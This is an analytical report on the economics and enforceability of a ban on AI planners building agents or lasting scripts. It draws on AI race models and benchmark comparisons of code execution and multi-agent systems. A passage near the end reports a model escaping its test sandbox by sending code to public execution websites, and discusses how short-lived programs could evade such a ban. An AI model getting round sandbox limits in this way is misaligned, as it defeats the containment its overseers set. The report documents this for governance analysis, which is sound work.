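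Other forecasts are often lower. In a survey quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), economists and AI experts expected extremely rapid AI progress by 2030 to lead to annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), presents three scenarios to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. At the other extreme, AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add as much as 30% a year. Only Sytsma separates agents from tools, while the other forecasts cover AI as a whole.

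The rule also differs from Tool World because people could still build agents that no planner had suggested. In the earlier example, with as many agents as workers, an economy that lost all its agents would lose 36% of its output. If people built nine out of ten of those agents anyway, it would lose about 3%. The real loss could be close to either figure, depending on how often people would think of a useful agent without a planner's help, which Sytsma had no reason to model. Tool World also can't be used to estimate the effect of an automation ban, because it doesn't restrict ordinary scripts.

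### A race between teams

Sytsma modelled one economy with no rivals, but warned that power could shift greatly towards a country if it alone adopted agents. Researchers study this competitive pressure using models with several rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out an early model of this kind. Armstrong also later argued that tools tend to propose agents.

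In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

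Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same *s*. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the winning AI works with probability *s* and the team then gains *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It has no reason to change anything when the gain equals the cost:

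*s* × *e* / µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

If this formula gives 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

When µ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level *s* of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, five teams each choose 0.4, and two teams each choose complete safety.

The parameter µ, which measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking, is the most relevant to the agent ban. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety because differences in skill usually decide who wins. If the ban reduces a planner's value by much less than the usual differences between companies' planners, companies can keep the ban and still compete. If agents account for most of a planner's value, µ is small and the model predicts that companies will abandon nearly all restraint.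 The analogy is loose because a market for planners can have many winners, and a company can lose a few customers and stay in business.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is more dangerous when every team knows every other team's capability, because the leader can then be only as careful as its lead allows. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. However, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk.

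### Spending a safety gain on performance

Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risks once an activity becomes safer. Robert Trager and four colleagues modeled how competition adds to this effect, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains their model.

For each level of safety, a company can reach some maximum level of performance, and it can get more performance by accepting more risk. Suppose researchers find a cheap way to make AI systems safer and share it with everyone. A company that keeps its performance the same becomes safer. But it can also raise performance until the whole safety gain is used up, and it will want to if its rivals are doing so.

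The exception is companies that already operate close to the highest performance anyone can achieve at a reasonable cost. They have little more to gain by taking more risks, so an improvement in safety does make them safer. Small safety improvements therefore most reliably make companies safer when those companies were not being careful before.

A company under an agent ban might compensate in a similar way. If its planner can't propose an agent to phone patients, the company could have it propose longer scripts with fewer human checks, or promise customers more than its plans can deliver. The rule blocks only one way of trading safety for performance. Whether companies would use the others depends on how much business they lose because of the rule.

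### When only one company holds back

Competition can explain most of a company's reluctance to slow down. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three AI labs that each decide how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. Going faster improves a lab's chance of leading the market but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

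Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard for a lab to accept the delay. Under a common rule that binds all three labs, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, which just covers the cost of waiting for profits. A lab that decides for itself requires 0.083. Of the difference, 0.005 arises because the lab counts only a third of the risk it adds, and 0.075 because it fears losing the market.

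These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions. Gan chose the strength of competition so that the labs would put half their computing power into research, and took the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from another group's scenario. If that chance is 25%, a racing lab demands a reduction of only 0.017, which is still almost seven times what a common rule requires.

With the 75% figure, a common rule that served the labs' joint interest would cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If just one lab slowed to the same pace, its rivals would cut their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance would fall to 57%. The careful lab acting alone would achieve 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk and give up much of its chance of leading the market.

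In Gan's model, when one lab slows a little, the others slow too if the market prize is large compared with what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, but speed up if the prize is smaller. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more optimistic in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms that divide resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, a firm that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down, and may even end up better off.

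A company that slows its research takes some pressure off its rivals, so they may slow down as well. The hope that rivals will follow is hard to transfer to a rule about plans, because a company that stops proposing agents loses customers to its rivals, who then have more reason to keep proposing them.

### When restraint pays without a law

Companies may still restrain themselves if they expect that a disaster would hurt them too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that care only about profit and can change how fast they develop AI at any time. In the model, safety research advances at a steady pace. There is no risk while the more capable firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once the AI exceeds that level, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

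Suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 4% a year, and that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If both slow to the pace of safety research, profits rise by 2% a year, so they give up 2 percentage points of growth. If racing carries a disaster risk equivalent to more than about 2% a year, both firms are better off slowing down together.

This compares only two shared outcomes, and each firm would gain still more by racing while the other held back. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, firms cannot sustain permanent restraint. When it is high, they hold back because each would lose too much by racing. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

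Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose only once and cannot respond to what they later see. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond, which is closer to a market in which companies watch each other for years. A breach of the agent ban would be easier to notice than secret research, since a company has to show customers its agents to profit from them.

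### A condition for keeping a limit

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) presents a simpler race game that includes the chance of being caught without precautions. Two developers share a market in proportion to their speed. Suppose the market is worth 100 in each round, precautions cost 5, and a developer without precautions works 1.5 times as fast. If both take precautions, each gets 45. If only one does, it gets 35 and the other gets 60. If neither does, each gets 50. Each developer therefore earns more by skipping precautions, whatever the other does.

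*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers discover a developer's carelessness and refuse its products, in which case the developer gains nothing that round. A 25% chance of discovery lowers the expected gain from carelessness from 60 to 45, so dropping precautions is no longer the better choice. If carelessness made the developer only 1.1 times as fast, a 14% chance would be enough.

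The same reasoning gives a general condition for keeping a limit such as the agent ban. Let *M* be the yearly profit of a company that breaks the limit, before any accidents or penalties. Keeping the limit costs it business worth *B* a year. An accident would cost the company *h*, and its yearly probability is *p*₁ if the company keeps the limit and *p*₂ if it doesn't. If the company breaks the limit, it has a chance *c* of paying a penalty *f*. Its expected profits are

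keeping the limit: *M* − *B* − *p*₁*h*

breaking the limit: *M* − *p*₂*h* − *cf*

Keeping the limit is more profitable when

*B* < (*p*₂ − *p*₁) × *h* + *c* × *f*

In words, the business lost must be smaller than the harm to the company avoided plus the expected penalty.

Suppose a planner company earns $1 billion a year. A serious accident would cost it $3 billion in compensation and lost customers, and breaking the limit raises the yearly chance of one from 0.5% to 1%. Obeying the limit therefore saves the company $15 million a year on average. It saves another $5 million a year on average by avoiding a 10% yearly chance of being caught and paying a $50 million penalty.

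| | Small loss | Large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profit lost to rivals | 1% | 15% |
| Business lost a year | $10 million | $150 million |
| Harm to the company avoided | $15 million | $15 million |
| Expected penalty | $5 million | $5 million |
| More profitable choice | Keep the limit | Break the limit |

In the large case, even certain detection would not be enough, because the harm avoided and the full $50 million penalty total only $65 million. The expected penalty would have to reach $135 million. That requires a fine of $1.35 billion if the chance of detection is 10%, but only $150 million if it is 90%, so better detection can make a very large fine unnecessary.

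The company counts only the harm to itself. If the same accident would also do $100 billion of damage to other people, the limit prevents another $500 million of expected damage a year, but the company has no financial reason to count that unless a court would make it pay. Most of the company's $150 million of lost business goes to rivals and is no loss to society.

Some kinds of harm count for less than others in this calculation. By keeping the limit, a company that sells a planner can avoid being blamed for a patient injured by an agent the planner built. It can't do much about a general catastrophe that rivals' agents may cause anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, gives this as a reason why firms may race even when they expect the result to be bad for them. They will suffer from a disaster whether or not they take part, so they may as well try to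 win.

*B* also depends on what rivals do. Suppose the first company to break the limit would win only $15 million of new business, because customers are not yet used to planners that propose agents. That is less than the $20 million it would lose in accidents and penalties, so nobody breaks the limit. Once several rivals have broken it and customers expect agents, a company that still keeps it loses $150 million. The limit can therefore last for years and then collapse soon after one company gives it up. It is also much harder to introduce where rivals already offer agents than to maintain where nobody does.

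Better agents can have the same effect. If the lost business starts at $10 million and grows by half every year, it passes $20 million in the second year. More capable agents may also cause worse accidents, which would raise the right-hand side of the condition. The limit lasts only if the expected harm and penalties grow about as fast as the lost business.

### The same condition for a country

For a government, lost business means slower growth and less power over rivals. Sytsma calculated that Tool World would need safety or other benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current GDP to make up for forgoing agents until 2045. If a catastrophe would cost a country the equivalent of 50 years of GDP, forgoing agents would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by roughly 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points. Sytsma considers this requirement relatively modest, given what a catastrophe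 could destroy.

A country that gives up agents on its own prevents only part of the danger. If it achieved a quarter of the risk reduction that all countries could achieve together, acting alone would be worthwhile only if the joint measure lowered the risk by at least about 10 to 22 points. The country would also fall behind, which matters more to governments the more they fear their rivals.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents the fear of losing the race with a number, *W*, the size of the winner's advantage. A country receives a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely. When *W* is near zero, losing is almost as good as winning, so a country has little reason to take risks. When *W* is near 1, a government may see little difference between losing the race and suffering a disaster.

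*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND analysis of the United States and China, models the simplest version of the game between them as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. An agreement to restrict agents would face the same problem unless each country lost more than it gained by breaking it.

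## Tests of AI models with and without the ability to write programs

Whether a company keeps a limit depends on how much business it loses by doing so, which is an unknown in the economic models. Controlled tests can measure something close to one part of that loss. Developers give an AI model the same questions twice, first letting it reason only in text, then also letting it write a program, run it, read the output and try again. If nothing else changes, the difference between the two scores is how much running code helps on those questions.

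These tests are only indirect evidence about the automation ban, which forbids scripts as well as agents. The models answer questions instead of writing plans, and their programs finish running before anyone grades the answer.

### What running code adds

The benefit of letting a model write programs varies greatly by task, as two pairs of scores in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) show. On BenchCAD, which asks a model to reproduce a machine part from pictures of it, the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 70.6% without the programming language Python and 83.4% with it. On MMMU Pro, a set of university-level questions about images, it scored 83% without tools and 84.6% with them.

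A gain of a few points means more when few points are left to gain, so it helps to calculate the share of failures that the tools remove:

share removed = (score with tools − score without) / (100 − score without)

On BenchCAD this is 12.8 / 29.4, or about 44%. On MMMU Pro it is 1.6 / 17, or about 9%.

BenchCAD gives partial credit, so "failures" describes its results only loosely. The grader divides space into small cubes and compares the cubes that the model's part fills with those that the real part fills. If each part fills 100 cubes and they share 80, together they fill 120, and the score is 80/120, or 67%. The model writes code in both versions of the test, because the answer is a short program that draws the part. With tools, it can also run the code, look at the resulting shape and correct the code before answering.

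Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has four more pairs. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.

| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography: reading specialised charts | Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 76% |
| BenchCAD: reproducing machine parts | Fable 5.1 | 43.7% | 84.3% | 72% |
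| ArXivMath: research-level mathematics | Mythos 5.1 | 91.3% | 93.9% | 29% |
| GDP.pdf: questions on professional documents | Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 85.1% | none |

Code helps most when the answer depends on measuring something precisely. A program can find the exact height of a curve in a chart, which a model looking at the whole image can only estimate. Code helps least when the task is to read and judge, as with the insurance contracts and dosage tables in GDP.pdf, though the slightly older Claude Fable 5 still gained 4.4 points from tools there.

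The mathematics test has 49 problems, and Mythos 5.1 tried each one four times, so the whole gain comes from five more correct answers out of 196. In the chart test, the model had a tool for cropping images as well as a computer for running programs. Cropping requires no programming, so code alone may account for less than the full 43.6 points. Anthropic found that having the model manipulate and crop images could be much cheaper than having it think for longer.

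The BenchCAD scores also show that the same restriction can affect competitors very differently. With tools, Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol are almost level, at 84.3% and 83.4%. Without them, Fable 5.1 falls 27 points behind. The comparison is slightly uneven because Anthropic made small corrections to the test and used only 1,000 of its 17,900 parts, though it has found that a sample of this size scores within about a point of the full test. If both companies had to stop their models from running code, OpenAI would gain an advantage in this kind of work without improving its model. Anthropic would have a reason to oppose the rule even if it applied to everyone.

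### Whether the gap closes as models improve

The loss from a ban on running code has not consistently shrunk as models improved, as it would if better models could do without programs what earlier ones needed them for. On BenchCAD, tools added 29.9 points to Claude Fable 5's score and 40.6 points to that of its successor, Fable 5.1. On the chart test, the gain from tools fell a little, from 47.6 points to 43.6.

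The chart gap may have narrowed much further since then. In a table Google DeepMind published with its two Gemini 4 models, they score 72.5% and 71.6% on Chartography, and GPT-6 Astra scores 71.0%. The table doesn't show whether the models had tools. But Fable 5.1 is listed at 46.2%, close to its score without tools and far below its score with them, so the others probably had none either. If so, the newer models read charts without tools far better than any model in Anthropic's September comparison. They may also do better with tools, so the remaining gap is unknown.

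Some announcements give only one score instead of separate scores with and without tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a single BenchCAD result, 95.9%, beside older models' scores that match their results with tools. Single scores make it harder to track how much running code helps. They also suggest that developers now regard running programs as a normal part of what a model does, and a planner without that ability would have to compete with models that have it.

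### When "tools" includes the web

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that are hard even for specialists, is one of the best-known tests with scores in both conditions. R&D World (2026) lists four models on it:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
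| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |

These gains are little evidence of how much running code helps. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on the exam, the tools also included web search and a program for opening web pages. Looking up an obscure fact and calculating an answer both raise a model's score, and the totals don't separate the two. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports a larger gain for its V4 Pro model, from 42.7% to 60.0%, according to LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, but does not specify the tools.

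An older comparison isolates the effect of running code. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports a score of 95% without tools and 100% with code execution on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 87% to 100%. Because both models reached the maximum score with code, the test can't show how much more code might have helped on harder problems.

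### How a program saves reading

Running code can also let a model reach the same answer with fewer resources. Gao and colleagues (2022) had a model write its reasoning on a mathematics problem as a program in *PAL* and left the arithmetic to the computer. Wang and colleagues (2024) extended this to tools with CodeAct, in which a model acted by writing code instead of issuing one fixed command at a time.

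OpenAI now sells a version called Programmatic Tool Calling. Suppose the clinic's planner has to find out which patients miss appointments most often, and one of its tools can look up the clinic's records. In the older arrangement, the tool sends 2,000 records back to the model, which has to read them all. With Programmatic Tool Calling, the work goes as follows:

1. The model writes a short program that requests the records and counts missed appointments for each patient.
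2. The program runs in a separate environment and calls the tool itself.
3. The tool sends the records to the program, so the model never sees them.
4. The program discards everything except the 50 patients with the most missed appointments.
5. The model reads that list and continues with the plan.

If each record takes 50 tokens, the model has to read 100,000 tokens in the older arrangement. In the new one, it might write 300 tokens of code and read a list of 500. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so the cost falls from 80 cents to less than 2 cents. The count is also more reliable, because a program doesn't skip or repeat records in a long list.

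Savings depend on how much of the data the model can ignore. When Anthropic introduced its own version in November 2025, it reported that average use on complex research tasks fell 37%, from 43,588 tokens to 27,297. In another article that month, it described a case in which the model loaded only the tool descriptions it needed, cutting 150,000 tokens to 2,000. The 37% average is a better guide to ordinary use than this 98.7% saving, which illustrates a favourable case.

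In *GPT-5.6*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) saw a resemblance to a feature of Anthropic's web search that lets a model run code on the search results before reading them. A company that sells planning by subscription pays for every token itself, so a ban on running code would raise its costs even on requests where plan quality stayed the same.

### Programs that call other models

A script can count and sort, but it can't judge whether a complaint is about price or rudeness. Recursive language models combine scripts with a language model's judgment. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored a long text outside the model, as data in a programming session. The model writes code that reads a few lines, searches for a phrase or cuts the text into pieces. The code can also send each piece to another model with a question and combine the replies.

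The tests used GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model. One test, OOLONG, requires a model to classify the entries in a long list and then answer questions about the totals. A harder version requires it to list all the pairs of entries that meet some condition.

| Method | OOLONG | Pairs version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the whole text | 44% | under 0.1% |
| GPT-5 writes code that cannot call models | 36% | 44% |
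| GPT-5 writes code that can call models | 56.5% | 58% |

On the first test, code alone made the results worse, probably because fixed instructions are bad at classifying sentences. On the second, code accounted for most of the improvement, because a program can check every pair more easily than a reader can. Calls to other models added about 20 points on the first test and 14 on the second.

The called models in this experiment only answered one question about one piece of text, so they were not agents. But whoever writes a rule would have to decide whether a program that calls a model still counts as a script. If it does not, the planner loses those 14 to 20 points, at least on work of this kind.

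The advantage may be smaller with current models, which handle long texts much better than GPT-5 did. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding particular passages in texts of about 500,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But finding a passage is easier than comparing every entry with every other, and programs are still well suited to those comparisons.

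### Throwaway and lasting programs

A throwaway program, such as the one that counts the clinic's missed appointments, starts and finishes while the planner is still preparing the plan. A lasting program, such as the script that messages patients every night, is part of the plan and runs after someone has approved it.

The automation ban forbids only lasting programs, so the tests measure the cost of a stricter rule, one that also stops the planner from running code while it thinks. Allowing throwaway programs recovers the entire measured loss:

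| Test | Loss if the planner may not run code | Loss if it may run throwaway programs |
|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.8 points | 0 |
| MMMU Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.6 points | 0 |
| Chartography, Fable 5.1 | 43.6 points | 0 |
| BenchCAD, Fable 5.1 | 40.6 points | 0 |

The planner would also keep the token savings. BenchCAD's answers are programs, but a person runs each one once to draw a part and then it stops, so it is not an autonomous component. However, if a company enforced the ban by rejecting any answer that contained code, the BenchCAD score would fall to zero.

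The zeros in the last column appear because these tests can't detect the automation ban's competitive disadvantage, which comes from work that has to continue after the plan is finished.

Throwaway programs can still reduce the clinic's loss. Suppose the planner uses one to analyse the records and finds that 600 of the 2,000 weekly appointments belong to patients who always come, even without a call. Staff then need to make only 1,400 calls, so the usefulness loss under the automation ban falls from 100 hours of staff time a week to 70. Analysis can't remove the remaining 70 hours, because someone or something has to contact the other patients.

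The list of reliable patients will also go out of date. The manager can ask the planner for a new one every Monday, and the planner can write and run its program again. This takes a few minutes a week and gives the clinic nearly all the benefit of a lasting script. Asking again also works well for monthly accounts or weekly rotas, but it fails for tasks that come up hundreds of times a day or need a response at night, such as offering a cancelled appointment to the next patient. If the manager sets up a timer to ask the question automatically and a program to carry out the answer, the clinic has built the loop that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011.

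The distinction has to cover what a program does as well as how long it runs. A program that calls tools could send 2,000 text messages in a minute and finish before the planner returned its plan. It would be a throwaway program by the definition above, but it would have done the forbidden script's job. A workable rule would let throwaway programs read and calculate but not send, buy or change anything outside their own environment.

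In internal testing, Anthropic found that a model with a tool for opening any web address could run its own code outside the test environment by passing it to public websites that execute code. When the company ran Humanity's Last Exam, it therefore limited the tool to addresses that had already come up, for example in the model's searches or on pages it had opened.

A time limit would probably be necessary as well. On FrontierSWE, a test of very long engineering and research tasks, the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on a single task. A planner working that long could keep a "throwaway" program running for most of a day. Without a deadline for returning its plan, it could keep the program running for as long as it kept working.

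## Tests of single agents against agents that create others

Some AI systems answer a hard request by starting several agents, collecting their results and shutting them down. Researchers have compared such systems with a single agent on the same tasks. These comparisons are the closest thing to a controlled test of a ban on building agents.

These tests cover only part of what the ban would take away. Every system tested has at least one agent, whereas a planner under the ban is not allowed to propose any. The scores therefore show how much a company would lose if it could use a single agent that could not create others.

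### How an agent divides its work

An agent that can delegate has tools for creating other agents and exchanging messages with them. *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of delegation on workplace tasks, describes an arrangement that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all support. Suppose a hospital group wants to compare ten suppliers of reminder systems:

1. The main agent divides the request into parts, here one for each supplier.
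2. It creates a subagent for each part, with written instructions and a short list of permitted tools.
3. Each subagent works in its own context, which is the text a model takes into account when it chooses its next step.
4. Each subagent returns its findings, and the main agent merges them into one answer.

OpenAI sells software developers a looser version, in which every subagent has the same model and tools as the main agent and can create its own subagents. By default, only three subagents work at once, but a single request has no fixed limit on the total.

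According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide for Codex users, the model becomes less reliable during a long session as test logs, error messages and notes pile up and bury the requirements and decisions. To avoid this, a subagent can read the material in a separate context and return a summary.

Dividing a task between agents can also reduce total reading, because a model rereads its whole context at every step. If a task takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, a single agent rereads about 4.95 million tokens. If the task splits into two 50-step halves, and the second needs only one result from the first, two agents reread about 2.5 million. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Use Subagents* that such a split never increases rereading if someone knows in advance where to make it. Real agents have to guess where to split a task, and a wrong guess can leave a subagent waiting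 for information that never arrives.

*SwarmBench* (2026) graded ten models on how well they divided a task, delegated the parts and merged the results. The models scored lowest on merging, and weaker models had particular trouble with it.

### Four agents against one

In July 2026, OpenAI published benchmark scores for a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent and for Ultra, a setting that runs four agents in parallel. The benchmarks included Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of command-line tasks; BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web; and SEC-Bench Pro, which requires a working demonstration of a security flaw.

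| Test | One agent | Four agents | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| BrowseComp | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

OpenAI reports that Ultra finishes demanding tasks sooner and uses more tokens, but it shows the size of both differences only in charts. OpenAI estimated the times with simulations based on how its models behave in ordinary use. The times cover only the main agent, while the token counts include all four.

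Whether a three-point gain is worth the money depends on the task. Suppose one agent costs $1 per task and four agents cost $4. Using four agents on a hundred tasks then costs an extra $300 and produces about three more successes, at nearly $100 each. A security firm would pay that to find a serious flaw, but a clinic would not pay it to move an appointment.

### Research with many agents

Anthropic reported a much larger gain in 2025. In its research system, a Claude Opus 4 agent directed subagents that ran on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*, the group scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone in the company's internal tests, which another AI model graded. This figure is relative, so if the single agent had scored 40, the group would have scored about 76.

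Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* gives the example of a request to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. Subagents divided up the work and found the answers, while a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The group also used far more computation. Anthropic found that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a group about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the group's advantage may come from reading and writing more. Anthropic added that most coding has fewer parts that agents can work on in parallel than research does.

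The Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January 2026, specifically to delegate. The model can direct a swarm of up to 100 subagents, which Moonshot reported could complete a task up to 4.5 times as fast. On BrowseComp, the model scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% with the swarm. But a single agent that cleared old material out of its context scored 74.9%, so about four-fifths of the gain was available without subagents.

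### Equal budgets

A company that gave up subagents could spend the money it saved on running its one agent for longer. A fair comparison therefore gives the single agent and the agent with subagents the same total amount of computation.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five group designs on questions that require several facts in a chain. In one design, agents solved successive steps and passed on their results. In another, two agents criticised each other's answers. The single agent and each group had the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers.

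With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, and the group designs answered between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6% and the best group design 42.3%. Most of the groups did better than the single agent with a limit of 100 tokens, but that is too few for either to reason usefully.

Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. A message that one agent writes for another cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it is based on, and may contain less. A single agent that makes good use of its whole context therefore has an advantage. This advantage disappears when the context is bad enough. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, the group that worked in successive steps did better than the single agent.

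These agents had no tools, and the models were Gemini 2.5 and two open model families that are now old. The experiment is good evidence that dividing a chain of reasoning among agents adds little by itself, but much weaker evidence about web search, where each agent can find something the others have not seen.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) checked nine earlier studies for the same problem. Researchers often compare a group of agents with one agent that answers once. A fairer comparison is with one agent that answers several times and chooses the most common answer. The group beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it had no advantage over the agent that answered several times.

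In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, whether debate among agents improved accuracy depended on what it was compared with. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single answer and 74.7% for a vote among the five agents' first answers, before any debate. The vote also used less computation than the debate.

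The paper also models how discussion can make answers worse. Suppose one round corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. If 60 out of 100 answers are right at the start, discussion corrects 12 and spoils 6. If 80 are right, it corrects 6 and spoils 8. The same discussion that helps a group of weak models can therefore make a group of good ones less accurate.

Voting requires short answers that a program can compare. Ten agents asked for a plan to reduce missed appointments, for example, would write ten different plans. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also shows that discussion cannot add information when all the agents start with the same material, but may add some when each has different evidence. This fits Anthropic's results, in which each subagent searched for something different.

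### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In one, the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. In the other three, the agents reported to a coordinator, discussed the task among themselves, or did both.

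| Task | One agent | Best group design | Change with best design | Change with worst design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

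The changes are relative to the single agent's score. Across all tasks and group designs, the average change was −0.3%, so a company that added agents without considering the task would on average have gained nothing.

The reasons for the two extremes are visible in the agents' records. In financial analysis, one agent studied news and regulation, another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and none of them had to wait for the others. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting it. In a group, only the third agent did necessary work, because the first two were assigned to research the recipe, which was an instant lookup, and to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

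Kim and colleagues gave single agents and groups the same total number of working rounds, but the groups still used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra computation. The results for software and command-line work are less precise, because each combination covered only 20 tasks.

From these results, Kim and colleagues estimated that additional agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold is a poor guide to what companies would lose today without subagents. If it held for current models, subagents would rarely be worth having, since one agent now passes that level on many tests. But OpenAI's single agent succeeded at 88.8% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, and four agents still did better. Ultra had more tokens to spend, and newer models may also be better at delegating.

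Yuan and colleagues tested newer models, running a single agent and four group methods on Codex's software, with at most four agents and no subagents creating others. Three of the group methods came from earlier research. The fourth, their own SAIGE, creates a subagent only where it predicts that the task will split cleanly. The scores below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model related to Sol.

| Test | One agent | Three earlier group methods | SAIGE |
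|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| NL2Repo: writing a whole program | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Deep Research Bench II: research reports | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| AgentIF-OneDay: everyday tasks | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

The groups of agents did worse than the single agent on both coding tests. Most of them did better than it on research and everyday tasks, and the method that chose carefully where to divide the work gained the most. The results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro were much the same, except that SAIGE narrowly beat the single agent at writing whole programs.

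Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the links between a task's steps. A link is a bridge if removing it would separate the task into two unconnected parts. Everyday tasks had nearly three bridges on average, so they could be split into about four parts. Coding tasks had fewer, because a change to a program usually depends on many earlier decisions. The researchers arrived at this explanation by studying the runs afterwards, so it still needs to be tested on new tasks.

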